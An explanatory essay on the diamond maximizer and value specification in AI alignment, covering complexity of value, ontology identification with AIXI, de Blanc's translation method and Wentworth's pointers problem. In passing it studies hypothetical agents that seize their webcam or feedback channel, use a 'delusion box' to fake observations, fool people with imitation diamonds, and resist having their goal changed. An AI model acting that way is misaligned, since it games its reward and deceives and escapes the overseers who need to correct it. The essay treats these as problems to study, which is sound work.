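# What the diamond maximizer problem shows about specifying values

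## What does the diamond maximizer separate from the complexity of human values?

The diamond maximizer is a hypothetical computer program that would make as much diamond as physically possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how anyone could write such a program, even with an absurdly large computer to run it on. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Nobody knows how to write the program, even though diamond is about as simple a goal as one could pick. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that the complexity of human values is not the only reason alignment is hard.

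The argument takes a few lines, but it depends on what "complexity" means, and the word has an exact sense here.

### Goals as functions, complexity as length

A utility function U assigns a number U(o) to each possible outcome o. An agent with such a function picks the action a whose outcomes score highest on average, which is the action with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a. Value specification means choosing U, or whatever serves the same purpose, so that an agent pursuing it brings about what its designers intended.

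Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a standard way for this job to go wrong (Arbital was a site of explanatory articles on alignment). A designer thinks of some options, sees that the best of them under U is a good one, and builds the agent. The agent then searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher but isn't good. For example, in 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data, expecting this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score higher by building devices that encrypt monotonous streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

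The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. "Print ab sixteen times" is a short program for a 32-character string. For 32 characters typed at random, the shortest program will almost certainly just contain the string. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest program for U, regardless of how long that program takes to run.

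### Three claims about human values

Complexity of value is the thesis that what humans want from an AI has no short description. Yudkowsky argued for much of it in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* and later split it into three propositions: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. The thesis concerns an AI whose goal must be complete when its designers finish it, so it doesn't cover a system that keeps learning from people or their writing.

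Intrinsic complexity means that human values consist of many independent facts that no single rule generates. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* supports this with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Most of these can't be treated merely as means to one or two others. Freedom makes people happier, for example, but a powerful agent that valued only happiness would have better ways of producing it than giving people freedom, such as filling the world with brains held at maximum happiness.

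Yudkowsky also imagines a designer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, with each answer leaving the next question unsettled. The AI first suggests a universe of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after that a person in a simulation. The designer then has to explain why relationships should be real, and then what makes a real one good.

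Incompressibility adds that these facts don't boil down to some neat principle. The argument for it is a count. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 such strings. A description of 990 bytes has 7,920 bits, so there are only about 2^7920 descriptions of that length or less, and each describes one string. At most about one string in 2^80, or one in 10^24, can lose even those ten bytes. (Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than one in 1,024, is true but far too modest: it is roughly what one gets for saving ten bits.)

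The count supplies only a starting presumption, because human values are not a string drawn at random. Something that looks like many separate facts can still follow from a short rule. One reader made this objection in the comment thread under *Value is Fragile*, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its utility function had 8,000 parts, yet a programmer could discard them all and rebuild what matters from the aim of winning at chess. Another reader answered that this works only because the parts were means to winning. If they had been ends in themselves, discarding them would have lost something. That answer seems right, but it leaves open whether people value the items on Frankena's list for themselves, and counting strings can't settle that.

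Yudkowsky allows for another exception. A very small program might pick out human values by rerunning evolution until a species much like humanity appeared. But the program would take absurdly long to run, and it would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings along the way. He therefore limits the thesis to methods that are practical and that people could accept.

Fragility is the claim that leaving a small part out of a description of human values can lose most of the value. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI that has only 950 of them may produce 0% of the value instead of 95%. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialing a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. In the best-known example, from *Value is Fragile*, a mind has nearly all of human value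 but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing again and again. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has the feelings of discovery and love without discovering or loving anything, and one that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure the second is possible. The claim is more limited than its reputation suggests, because only some omissions would destroy everything, depending on which 50 bytes are missing.

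*Value is Fragile* offers these as illustrations more than as an argument. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) supplies a mechanism, using a model in which people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a robot maximizes a function that covers only some of those attributes. As the robot increases the attributes in its function, each further unit of resources it uses benefits people less. It frees those resources by reducing the attributes left out, and the harm per unit freed does not shrink. Eventually every such trade leaves people worse off, and their true utility can fall arbitrarily low. The result depends on diminishing returns of this kind and on people not intervening.

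The economist Robin Hanson read all of Yudkowsky's posts on the subject and still disagreed. In the same comment thread, he asked whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced good values if they are such a small target. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate to people because they judge it with the values it gave them. This explains the apparent coincidence, but "value" now means value by human standards, and the thesis is about how easily an AI could miss that particular target. Another commenter accepted that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal would probably make a dull universe, but thought this would require a single agent with an overwhelming advantage over all others.

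### The diamond problem

Yudkowsky wanted a goal with none of this trouble. His definition counts carbon atoms that form covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that such atoms spend in that condition:

U(h) = τ₁(h) + τ₂(h) + τ₃(h) + …

Here τᵢ(h) is how long carbon atom i has four carbon neighbors in history h, measured along the atom's own path as relativity requires.

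The first version of the page defined diamond as carbon atoms with three neighbors instead of four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three, so an agent built to that draft might well have filled the universe with graphite. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether the number should be four, and Yudkowsky changed it. The mistake shows an advantage of short definitions, since a stranger could find it by reading one sentence, and nobody could check Frankena's list that way. Yudkowsky leaves finer points, such as what counts as a bond, to the reader, and accepts any crisp definition that has no unforeseen maximum at something people wouldn't recognize as diamond. He therefore stipulates that the definition is safe rather than proving it.

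If the stipulation holds, it removes the need to convey complex values, the problem of unforeseen maxima, and a related difficulty that *Edge instantiation* illustrates with smiles. An AI told to produce as many smiles as possible would make them as small as possible, covering everything in molecular smiley faces. Extreme solutions like this are bad because the measure left out something people wanted. The measure for diamond supposedly leaves nothing out, so the most extreme solution is also the best one.

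Assuming unlimited computing power removes the need for shortcuts, and *Unbounded analysis* uses chess to explain why this assumption is useful. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line of play. No real computer could run it, and Deep Blue's win was still 47 years away, but Shannon knew what work a chess program had to do. Edgar Allan Poe didn't know this when he wrote about a supposed chess automaton more than a century earlier, and he argued that no machine could ever play. Someone who can't describe a solution even with infinite computing power likewise doesn't know what work the solution has to do.

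Many difficulties remain. The computer is enormous but physical, so it is part of the world that the program acts on. That world also contains other agents and obeys unknown laws. Yudkowsky also poses a simpler "unreflective" version, in which the agent runs on an idealized computer outside the world and exchanges only observations and actions with it. *Ontology identification*, a companion article, adds that this agent meets no others like itself.

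| Difficulty in the full problem | What it involves | In the unreflective version |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective stability | Keeping the same goal when the agent rewrites itself | Gone |
| The anvil problem | Grasping that an anvil dropped on its own hardware would stop it | Gone |
| Subagents | Building other agents that also work for diamond | Gone |
| Newcomblike problems | Choosing well when others can predict the choice | Gone |
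| Logical uncertainty | Reasoning about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out | Gone |
| Naturalized induction | Learning the laws of a world that contains the learner | Gone |
| Ontology identification | Finding what "diamond" refers to inside its own model of the world | Remains |

Yudkowsky says only that it "seems plausible" that the last row is the main thing left. The entry for subagents is doubtful, since an agent outside the world could still order the construction of machines inside it. Even so, the unreflective version is unsolved. *Unbounded analysis* reports that a simple program, based on the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI design, is known for an agent behind the same barrier whose only goal is a high reward signal from its senses, but nobody can finish the program when the goal is diamond instead.

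### From diamonds to values

In steps, the inference runs as follows.

1. If the complexity thesis is right, an AI that pursues human values needs a goal with a long description.
2. Replace that goal with diamond, whose description takes a few lines, and grant unlimited computing power.
3. Nobody can write the program even then.
4. So something besides the length of the goal's description makes the original problem hard.

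This is a sound way to reason about causes. If an effect remains after you remove a supposed cause, that cause wasn't the only one. But the conclusion also needs the premise that whatever blocks the diamond program would block a program for human values. That is easy to grant for most rows of the table, because an agent that loses its goal when it rewrites itself will lose any goal. It is less obvious for ontology identification, where the difficulty might come partly from stating goals in terms of atoms.

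The inference also doesn't show how much of the difficulty of alignment comes from complexity, since step 3 would be the same whether complexity accounted for most of it or a small part. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's article that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people really care about. If he is right, complexity adds little to the difficulty.

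"Hard" in step 3 means only that no solution is known. Chess was unsolved in this sense when Poe wrote, and the missing idea turned out to fit in a sentence. The diamond problem could also have a simple solution. Its goal is to make as much diamond as physically possible, which is far more than a diamond factory needs. Arbital describes proposals to give an AI tasks of limited scope, or to have it try less hard for the maximum, and a failure to write an unlimited maximizer isn't direct evidence against these proposals.

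The complexity thesis might look like a rival explanation of why alignment is hard, but the diamond maximizer already has a place inside it. Yudkowsky introduces the thesis by supposing that diamond maximizers are possible and asking how much more it would take to build something that does right. If the answer were "scarcely more", a good AI might not be especially hard to build. As a rough sketch:

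length of a program for human values ≈ shared machinery + description of human values

length of a diamond maximizer ≈ shared machinery + description of diamond

The thesis is that the last term in the top line is far larger than the one in the bottom line. The diamond problem is that nobody can write the shared machinery, which includes whatever connects a description to the world. Neither claim is evidence against the other.

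Unlimited computing power complicates the comparison a little. Yudkowsky excluded the tiny program that re-runs evolution partly because no real computer could run it, but the diamond problem assumes a computer that could. With that much power, human values might have a fairly short description. But the program would still have to recognize a species like humanity and determine what it valued, which looks like a specification problem again.

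Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the term that the diamond problem sets aside. In their model a designer gives a very capable agent an approximate reward function r̂ in place of the true one, r\*, and the agent maximizes r̂ with full knowledge of its environment. They prove a lower bound on the information, in bits, that r̂ must carry about r\* if the true value is to reach a safety threshold V†:

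I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V̄ and σ̄ are the average and the spread of the true reward when the agent maximizes a reward function that carries no information about what the designer wants. D measures how far the threshold lies above that level, and it grows without limit as the level falls to zero. The number p is the best average chance of bringing about any one chosen outcome. If p is one in a million, the designer needs to store roughly a million safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues guess that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to store.

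The theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the reward of another. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes, but still not between them. The model therefore assumes an extreme form of complexity and derives its consequences. Those consequences don't apply to diamond, because a few lines specify the reward of every outcome. The model also assumes that an agent will pursue whatever reward function over outcomes its designer gives it, and nobody knows how to make an agent do that for diamond.

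### Naming a goal and having one

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, draws a different lesson from the same problem. Yudkowsky's article uses diamonds to show that even a simple goal is hard to identify, because a designer with an excellent maximizer still can't specify "diamond" in terms the agent can use. Soares (2023), in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…"*, questions whether there will be a maximizer at all. He expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate part that holds a goal for the rest of the system to serve. Such a mind's behavior would depend on how it happened to resolve its internal conflicts. He thinks that building a mind with anything like a "goal slot" that stays stable while the system reflects on itself and changes would take a mastery of cognition that nobody is likely to reach without aiming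 for it.

Soares thinks that a full superintelligence would eventually come to act on one goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal. He describes the diamond maximizer as one attempt to draw researchers' attention to this problem. People sometimes respond with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but he doesn't find these very informative. He says the post clarifies his view rather than arguing for it, so it is better evidence of what he means than of how the first such minds will turn out.

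Either of the two difficulties could be solved without solving the other. A machine that steadily filled the universe with some structure nobody had chosen would have the single stable goal that Soares is asking about, but its designers would be no closer to specifying diamond. A machine could also have a flawless concept of diamond but no settled goal. The full diamond problem contains both difficulties. The unreflective version mostly leaves Soares's out, since it assumes an ideal agent that maximizes whatever utility function it receives, and only the function has to be specified.

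## Why is "make diamond" hard to specify when diamond is easy to define?

Yudkowsky's definition refers to carbon atoms in the world, but an agent plans with a model of the world and needs some way to count the diamond in that model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. First, the designer may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, because physics may have undiscovered layers below quarks. Second, even a designer who knows this perfectly may be unable to find diamond among the ones and zeros of the agent's model. Unlimited computing power doesn't remove either obstacle, as AIXI illustrates.

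### What AIXI can be told to want

AIXI is an idealized agent that sends actions to its environment and receives percepts, each made up of an observation and a numerical reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the design, assumes only that some computable process generates the percepts. AIXI therefore considers every computable environment ν and weights each one like this:

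weight of ν ∝ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions)

K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, and the second factor is the probability that ν assigned to what AIXI has seen. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. AIXI then acts to maximize expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out very unsure about both the environment and the reward function, and learns about both from experience. No real computer could run AIXI, but that doesn't matter for the diamond problem.

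Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that only has to turn actions into predicted percepts. The designer knows what the predictions mean, because they are meant to match the bits from a webcam, but the rest of the program can have any structure. In one of Arbital's examples, a program simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and gets it to predict AIXI's next input. To count the diamond around AIXI, a utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, read its thoughts, and locate its concept of diamond. Even then, it would get an answer only if the civilization had already worked out the amount.

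*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to allow almost any utility function over histories of actions and percepts in place of the reward. The function must satisfy a kind of continuity, because otherwise an agent might always do better by waiting one more step, and no best policy would exist. In principle, such a function could express the diamond goal as "the expected amount of diamond, given everything the agent has done and seen". But computing that expectation requires counting the diamond in each hypothesis about the world, and nobody knows how to do that.

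If AIXI were told to maximize pictures of diamonds from its webcam, it would get the pictures, perhaps by building a machine that seizes the webcam and feeds it images. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) recounts a general version of this argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who gave agents a "delusion box" that can alter observations before the agent receives them. If the box would yield a reward of 1 at every step and the agent can average only 0.9 without it, their bounds show that using the box is better once the agent is more than about 91% sure that the box exists. Exploring can raise the agent's confidence past that point.

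Hibbard's answer is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. For example, Hibbard's dogs were out of sight at the time of writing, but Hibbard used a mental model of where they were and what they were doing to judge that they were reasonably happy. An agent like this gains nothing from a picture it knows is fake. However, its designer now has to identify which part of the model represents the dogs.

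### AIXI-atomic

The simplest way to make a model readable is to fix its format in advance. Arbital gives the example of hypothetical programmers from about 1900 who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, represents matter as a collection of atoms, each with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to.

1. It considers only simulated universes of indivisible atoms that obey classical physics, and it gives simpler universes a higher starting probability.
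2. A fixed rule turns the light that reaches the webcam in each simulated universe into predicted readings. The agent updates its probabilities by comparing these with the real readings.
3. For each action, it runs the universes forward and counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects.
4. It takes the action with the highest probability-weighted count over some finite period.

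The programmers also patch the classical rules until those rules reproduce every phenomenon observed so far. If the universe were made of indivisible atoms, this would seem to solve the unreflective version of the problem.

Our universe has nuclei and quantum fields. When AIXI-atomic sees the results of nuclear experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. The simplest explanation left is probably an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer. On that hypothesis, a diamond in a jeweler's window is a pattern in the computer's memory, so it doesn't count as diamond. Arbital doesn't guess what the agent would do. The agent's predictions could still be excellent, so its designers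 might not notice the mistake by checking them.

Letting the agent consider other kinds of physics doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the function returns zero for any universe in which it finds no type-6 objects. After the nuclear experiments, the agent gives those universes a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ and gives universes of indivisible atoms the remaining 10⁻⁹. Action A would turn a real planet into diamond, and would make 5 units of diamond if the universe were atomic. The agent would instead choose action B, which would make no real diamond but would make 6 units in the atomic case.

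Expected utility of A = (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 0 + 10⁻⁹ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁹

Expected utility of B = (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 0 + 10⁻⁹ × 6 = 6 × 10⁻⁹

The agent picks B. It would also pick B if the atomic case had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because that shrinks both totals by the same factor. Returning 7 instead of zero wouldn't change the choice either, because it adds the same amount to both totals. An agent that is indifferent to everything that happens in the universes it believes in makes the same choices as one that gives those universes zero probability.

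Programmers today could start with quantum fields, but people have known about those for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. Arbital also predicts trouble long before any new physics, as soon as the agent finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. One model records 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers directly would encourage the opposite behavior after retraining, although nothing in the environment has changed.

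### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent with common sense would learn about nuclei and decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. Getting an agent to do this is the utility rebinding problem, and Arbital has no candidate formula for it.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* advises people in the same situation that, when X turns out to consist of Y, they should by default value Y as they valued X. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake and learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles should conclude that a warm summer still contains what they wanted. This seems like good advice, but it describes the result of a successful rebinding and doesn't help anyone find Y. It is also harder to apply if the old concept lumped different things together, such as the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers.

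Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave a procedure that does look for Y, at least in very small models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, along with tables of how each action changes the state and what the agent senses in it. If U assigns utilities to the old model's states, then the utility of a new state s is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

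where the sum runs over the old states o, and φ(o | s) is the probability with which s translates into o. To choose φ, the procedure also sets up a translation in the other direction, and adjusts the pair until each model predicts the other as well as possible. For example, one can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what happens if the agent moves left, and translate the answer back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. Only the structure of the models matters, so the designer doesn't have to understand the new model's labels.

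De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of a simple search. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third cell of the original corridor.

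| New cell | Translates into | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-end goal carries over as anyone would hope, but it is an easy case because the agent's sensors mark the right end. With the other goal, the agent would stand in new cell 4, which, like old cell 3, is one step from the right end. But old cell 3 was also two steps from the left end, and a designer who had that in mind would want new cell 3. The two models don't contain the information needed to decide which cell is correct.

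De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it is not computationally tractable for large ones. It also has to translate every new state into some mixture of old ones, even a state with no real counterpart. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, mentions a system whose goal is to find the sister of a person who has none. A translation that must always return something would presumably return somebody anyway. Pärnpuu argues more broadly that ontology identification covers several problems of different difficulty, some about a model's level of detail and others about context. The gap between the two goals in the corridor makes that plausible.

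### Finding diamond in a model nobody wrote

Most of the other proposals start by restricting the agent to hypotheses that people can read. One candidate format is the dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables with explicit causal links over time. These networks are very general, but unlike arbitrary programs, they specify what caused what. The hope described on Arbital is that the best hypothesis in some such language would already contain diamond as a natural category. But if the world doesn't fit the language well, the simplest network may be one that simulates some other, unreadable program, which is the same problem that made AIXI-atomic fail.

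Even in a readable model, someone has to pick out category 803,844. A program could search the model for anything that matches a description, such as things made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons that bond to four things of the same kind. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed. The description has to include the composition because silicon atoms in a crystal also bond to four of their own kind.

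Hibbard gives a small example in which the environment has three true-or-false variables and the agent can observe only two. The agent's goal is to make its action match "the environment variable that is not observed". The observations cycle through seven combinations, and two such variables have only four joint states, so the agent is very likely to infer that a third exists. The description in its goal then picks out that variable in the learned model. The agent also leaves the delusion box alone, because the environment has some randomness and false observations would make its estimate of the hidden variable worse. The example works because exactly one variable fits the description. Hibbard acknowledges that such a description could match nothing or several things, and that designers have to know enough about the environment to rule that out.

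Another idea is to show the agent pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused them. But the causes of a picture include the light that reached the camera, the stone, the pressure that formed the stone underground, and the laws of physics. Varying the pictures might rule out some of these causes, but nobody has shown that any particular set would leave only diamond. Arbital also describes a problem called Christiano's hack, in which a distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the AI, so that the most probable cause of the AI's sensory data was whatever the superintelligence chose.

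When several candidates remain, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant instead of maximizing a mixture of the candidates. But it would have to know what a programmer is, and after its model of physics changes, it might find only quantum fields where its programmers used to be. If the designers define a programmer's answer as a signal on a certain channel, the agent has a reason to seize the channel, just as it did with the webcam. Asking looks more promising for an AI of limited ambition whose representation of the world stays fixed, or changes slowly enough for people to read the updates. According to Arbital, such systems might avoid the problem in practice.

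### How crisp is diamond?

The definition of diamond has borderline cases, but most of them don't affect what a maximizer would do. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon-12. Someone else might exclude carbon-14, but an arbitrary choice is good enough because a maximizer would make carbon-12 either way. The same 84 protons and neutrons make seven atoms of carbon-12 but only six of carbon-14, and carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years.

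Neopentane is harmless for a similar reason. In this small molecule, one carbon atom bonds to four others, so one atom per molecule counts as diamond. But neopentane takes six times as much mass per counted atom as diamond does, so a maximizer wouldn't make it.

Lonsdaleite, a mineral found in some meteorites, also consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but its crystal has hexagonal symmetry, while ordinary diamond's is cubic. It scores as well per atom as diamond, so an agent might fill the universe with lonsdaleite if it were slightly easier to make. A designer who wants only ordinary diamond should add a clause about the crystal structure, but the definition can stay as it is if either mineral will do.

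The borderline cases that matter are therefore the ones that score at least as well as the intended result. A loose definition of "bond" could create a worse case, because it might reward some easy-to-make arrangement of carbon that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky rules this out by stipulating that the definition has no unforeseen maximum.

Arbital compares the question of whether carbon-14 counts as diamond to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. In both cases, a familiar category turns out to have several parts, and something new has only some of them. Nobody is wronged if carbon-14 doesn't count as diamond, but whether chimpanzees count as people determines how much to care about them, so it would be a mistake to settle that question arbitrarily.

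### Is a good definition enough?

If the definition needs only a few extra clauses, it might seem that a crystallographer could solve the whole problem. An agent like AIXI has an explicit slot for a utility function. Experts could write a specification that covers the lattice, the permitted isotopes and the treatment of flaws, debug it, and put it in the slot.

The usual answer is that someone still has to locate the definition's terms in the agent's model, which is correct for the agents described above. Wyeth and Hutter's agent has a slot for a function of actions and percepts, and Hibbard's has one for a function of a model's states. To use "carbon" in either function, someone must first write code that finds carbon in those inputs.

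But the objection is stronger than this reply allows, because a detailed definition also helps with the search. Carbon has particular bonds, isotopes and neighbors in the periodic table, and the more of these facts one lists, the fewer structures in a model will fit them all. With enough facts, perhaps only one would. De Blanc's procedure found the right end of the corridor by its relations to everything else, without using labels. But no one has proven that every accurate model contains a clean match, or that an algorithm could find it. The match would also have to stay accurate while the agent optimizes for it. Everitt and colleagues warn that if a reward function assigns the wrong reward to some of the agent's belief states, the agent may be able to score well by getting into those states.

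One reader of Arbital's article questioned the framing. When an AI's model of physics changes, the reader argued, it can presumably reuse whatever mechanism it first used to learn what "programmer" refers to. Its beliefs about what the word refers to might even adjust automatically. Six months later the reader still thought so, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently. On this view, the problem arises only because the example is diamond, a goal so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world by hand.

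The objection seems right about AIXI-atomic, which nobody would build. But it depends on a mechanism that ties a word to something in the world and makes the agent pursue that thing, and the same reader accepted that getting agents to care about the real world seems to be a real problem.

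## What does Wentworth's pointers problem add?

A mechanism that ties the word "diamond" to something in the world has to start from what the person using the word has in mind. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took up this part of the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he asked what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to the things in a person's model that the person cares about.

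### A person as a Bayesian agent

Wentworth models a person as an ideal Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every claim and updates it correctly on evidence. The agent's world-model is a set of variables X linked by cause and effect, and the agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function that takes these variables as inputs. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Human eyes detect light, but people's world-models contain trees, cars and other people's moods, which are what people care about.

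Such a model can be far too large to compute in full. If utility is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare its options by looking at X₃ alone. So someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger. Nobody could infer how much the person values it from their choices, because none of those choices affects the stranger in a way the person can predict.

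Wentworth has two intuitions about values like these, and they are hard to combine. One is that people care about what is actually true. If a friend went missing ten years ago, you want the friend to be living happily, even though you may never find out. The other is that the things people value exist first in their models of the world. People had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and some of the things they value may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do.

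This leaves the AI with a dilemma over which model to use. If it predicts the future with the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may have no variables that the person's utility function can take as input. The designers can't solve this by improving the person's model, because they don't get to choose it.

Asking the person for guidance doesn't avoid the dilemma either. Suppose the AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A world with a hidden genocide will rank well, and the AI may conclude that people prefer mass killings to be hidden. The AI could describe its possible actions instead, but then the person has to predict the results, perhaps using a model of the world that can't represent them. For example, nobody before modern biology could have ranked different uses of genetic engineering.

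Wentworth concludes that the "values" part is conceptually easier than the "pointers" part. In 2020 he considered pointers the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates people.

### Ten diamonds or a thousand imitations

Suppose a person wants as many diamonds as possible, and an AI has two plans. Plan A makes 10 diamonds, which the person would recognize. Plan B makes 1,000 imitations, and the person would judge each one 95% likely to be diamond.

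| What the AI maximizes | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's estimate of the number of diamonds | 10 | 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 | B |
| The number of diamonds | 10 | 0 | A |

Plan B ranks higher on the person's estimate as long as each stone seems more than 1% likely to be diamond, so the imitations don't have to be good.

To choose plan A, the AI needs accurate beliefs about the stones, and it needs to aim at diamonds rather than at the person's opinion of them. It also needs something to connect the two. Say that the AI represents a stone as an arrangement of atoms, s. It needs a function T(s) that equals 1 when the person's concept of diamond applies to that arrangement and 0 when it doesn't. It can then add up, over all the stones in a plan,

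Σ P(s) × T(s)

where P(s) is the AI's own probability for each arrangement. The total is 10 for plan A and 0 for plan B. Ordinary science can supply P, but T is the pointer. Without it, an AI could know the position of every atom in every stone and still be unable to count the diamonds.

If the goal is other people's happiness instead of diamonds, plan A might make 10 people happy, while plan B gives 1,000 people a smile that the person finds 95% convincing. The arithmetic is the same, but T is much harder to write. For diamond, T is roughly Yudkowsky's definition, and most people would accept a chemist's verdict about a stone. Happiness has no comparable definition in terms of brain states.

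Suppose plan B works by giving people a drug that keeps them cheerful while their lives go badly. Plan B scores 1,000 if T counts pleasant feelings, but 0 if T counts people whose lives are going well by their own standards. The AI could know everything about those 1,000 brains and still not know which plan is better, because it doesn't know what the person meant, and the person may never have decided.

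### How the two problems differ

The diamond problem is mostly about one agent whose goal has to survive changes in its model. Wentworth's problem is about translating between two minds, and it would arise even if neither learned anything new. The two problems overlap a good deal, since a designer who can't find diamond in an agent's unreadable model is also failing to translate. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, similarly thought in a review of *The Pointers Problem* that the question was important but not that novel, because de Blanc had posed nearly the same one for a single agent that changes its ontology.

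A more important difference is where the goal comes from. Yudkowsky stipulates a sound definition of diamond, and the word very probably refers to something real, since anyone can examine a piece of diamond with an instrument. Wentworth starts from whatever is in a person's head, which may include things that don't exist, such as ghosts or perpetual motion machines. He thinks many ordinary concepts avoid this problem, because even an alien with a completely different model could notice that examining one tree tells you something about other trees.

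The pointers problem arises even with one latent variable, so it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that complexity isn't the only difficulty. But complexity can make the problem worse. Suppose a person's values depend on 100 latent variables, each with an independent 99% chance of translating correctly. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if value is fragile, a single failure could be very harmful. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a good general method might get nearly all of them right. However, no method can find a referent for something that doesn't exist, and the more things a person values, the more likely it is that one of them isn't real.

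When something people value turns out not to exist, how much that matters depends on what else they base on it. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, imagines a society in which people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation, drop the values too, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. An AI that could predict their reaction would have no problem here, unless they didn't trust that reaction and would want to think it over first. A reader replied that the example seemed contrived, because most of a person's values, such as protecting family, don't really depend on ghosts. That is probably right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about happiness or free choice, if either turns out to be a confused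 idea.

### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Abram Demski, the alignment researcher from whom Wentworth borrowed the problem's name, suggested resolving the dilemma by having the AI adopt the person's prior along with their utility function. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they start with, which also determines how they would respond to new evidence. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and you don't trust that belief, it may make plans you don't trust even if it has your utility function exactly right. If you would trust the AI's better model after seeing the evidence for it, an AI with your prior would trust it too, so adopting your prior wouldn't require giving up the better model.

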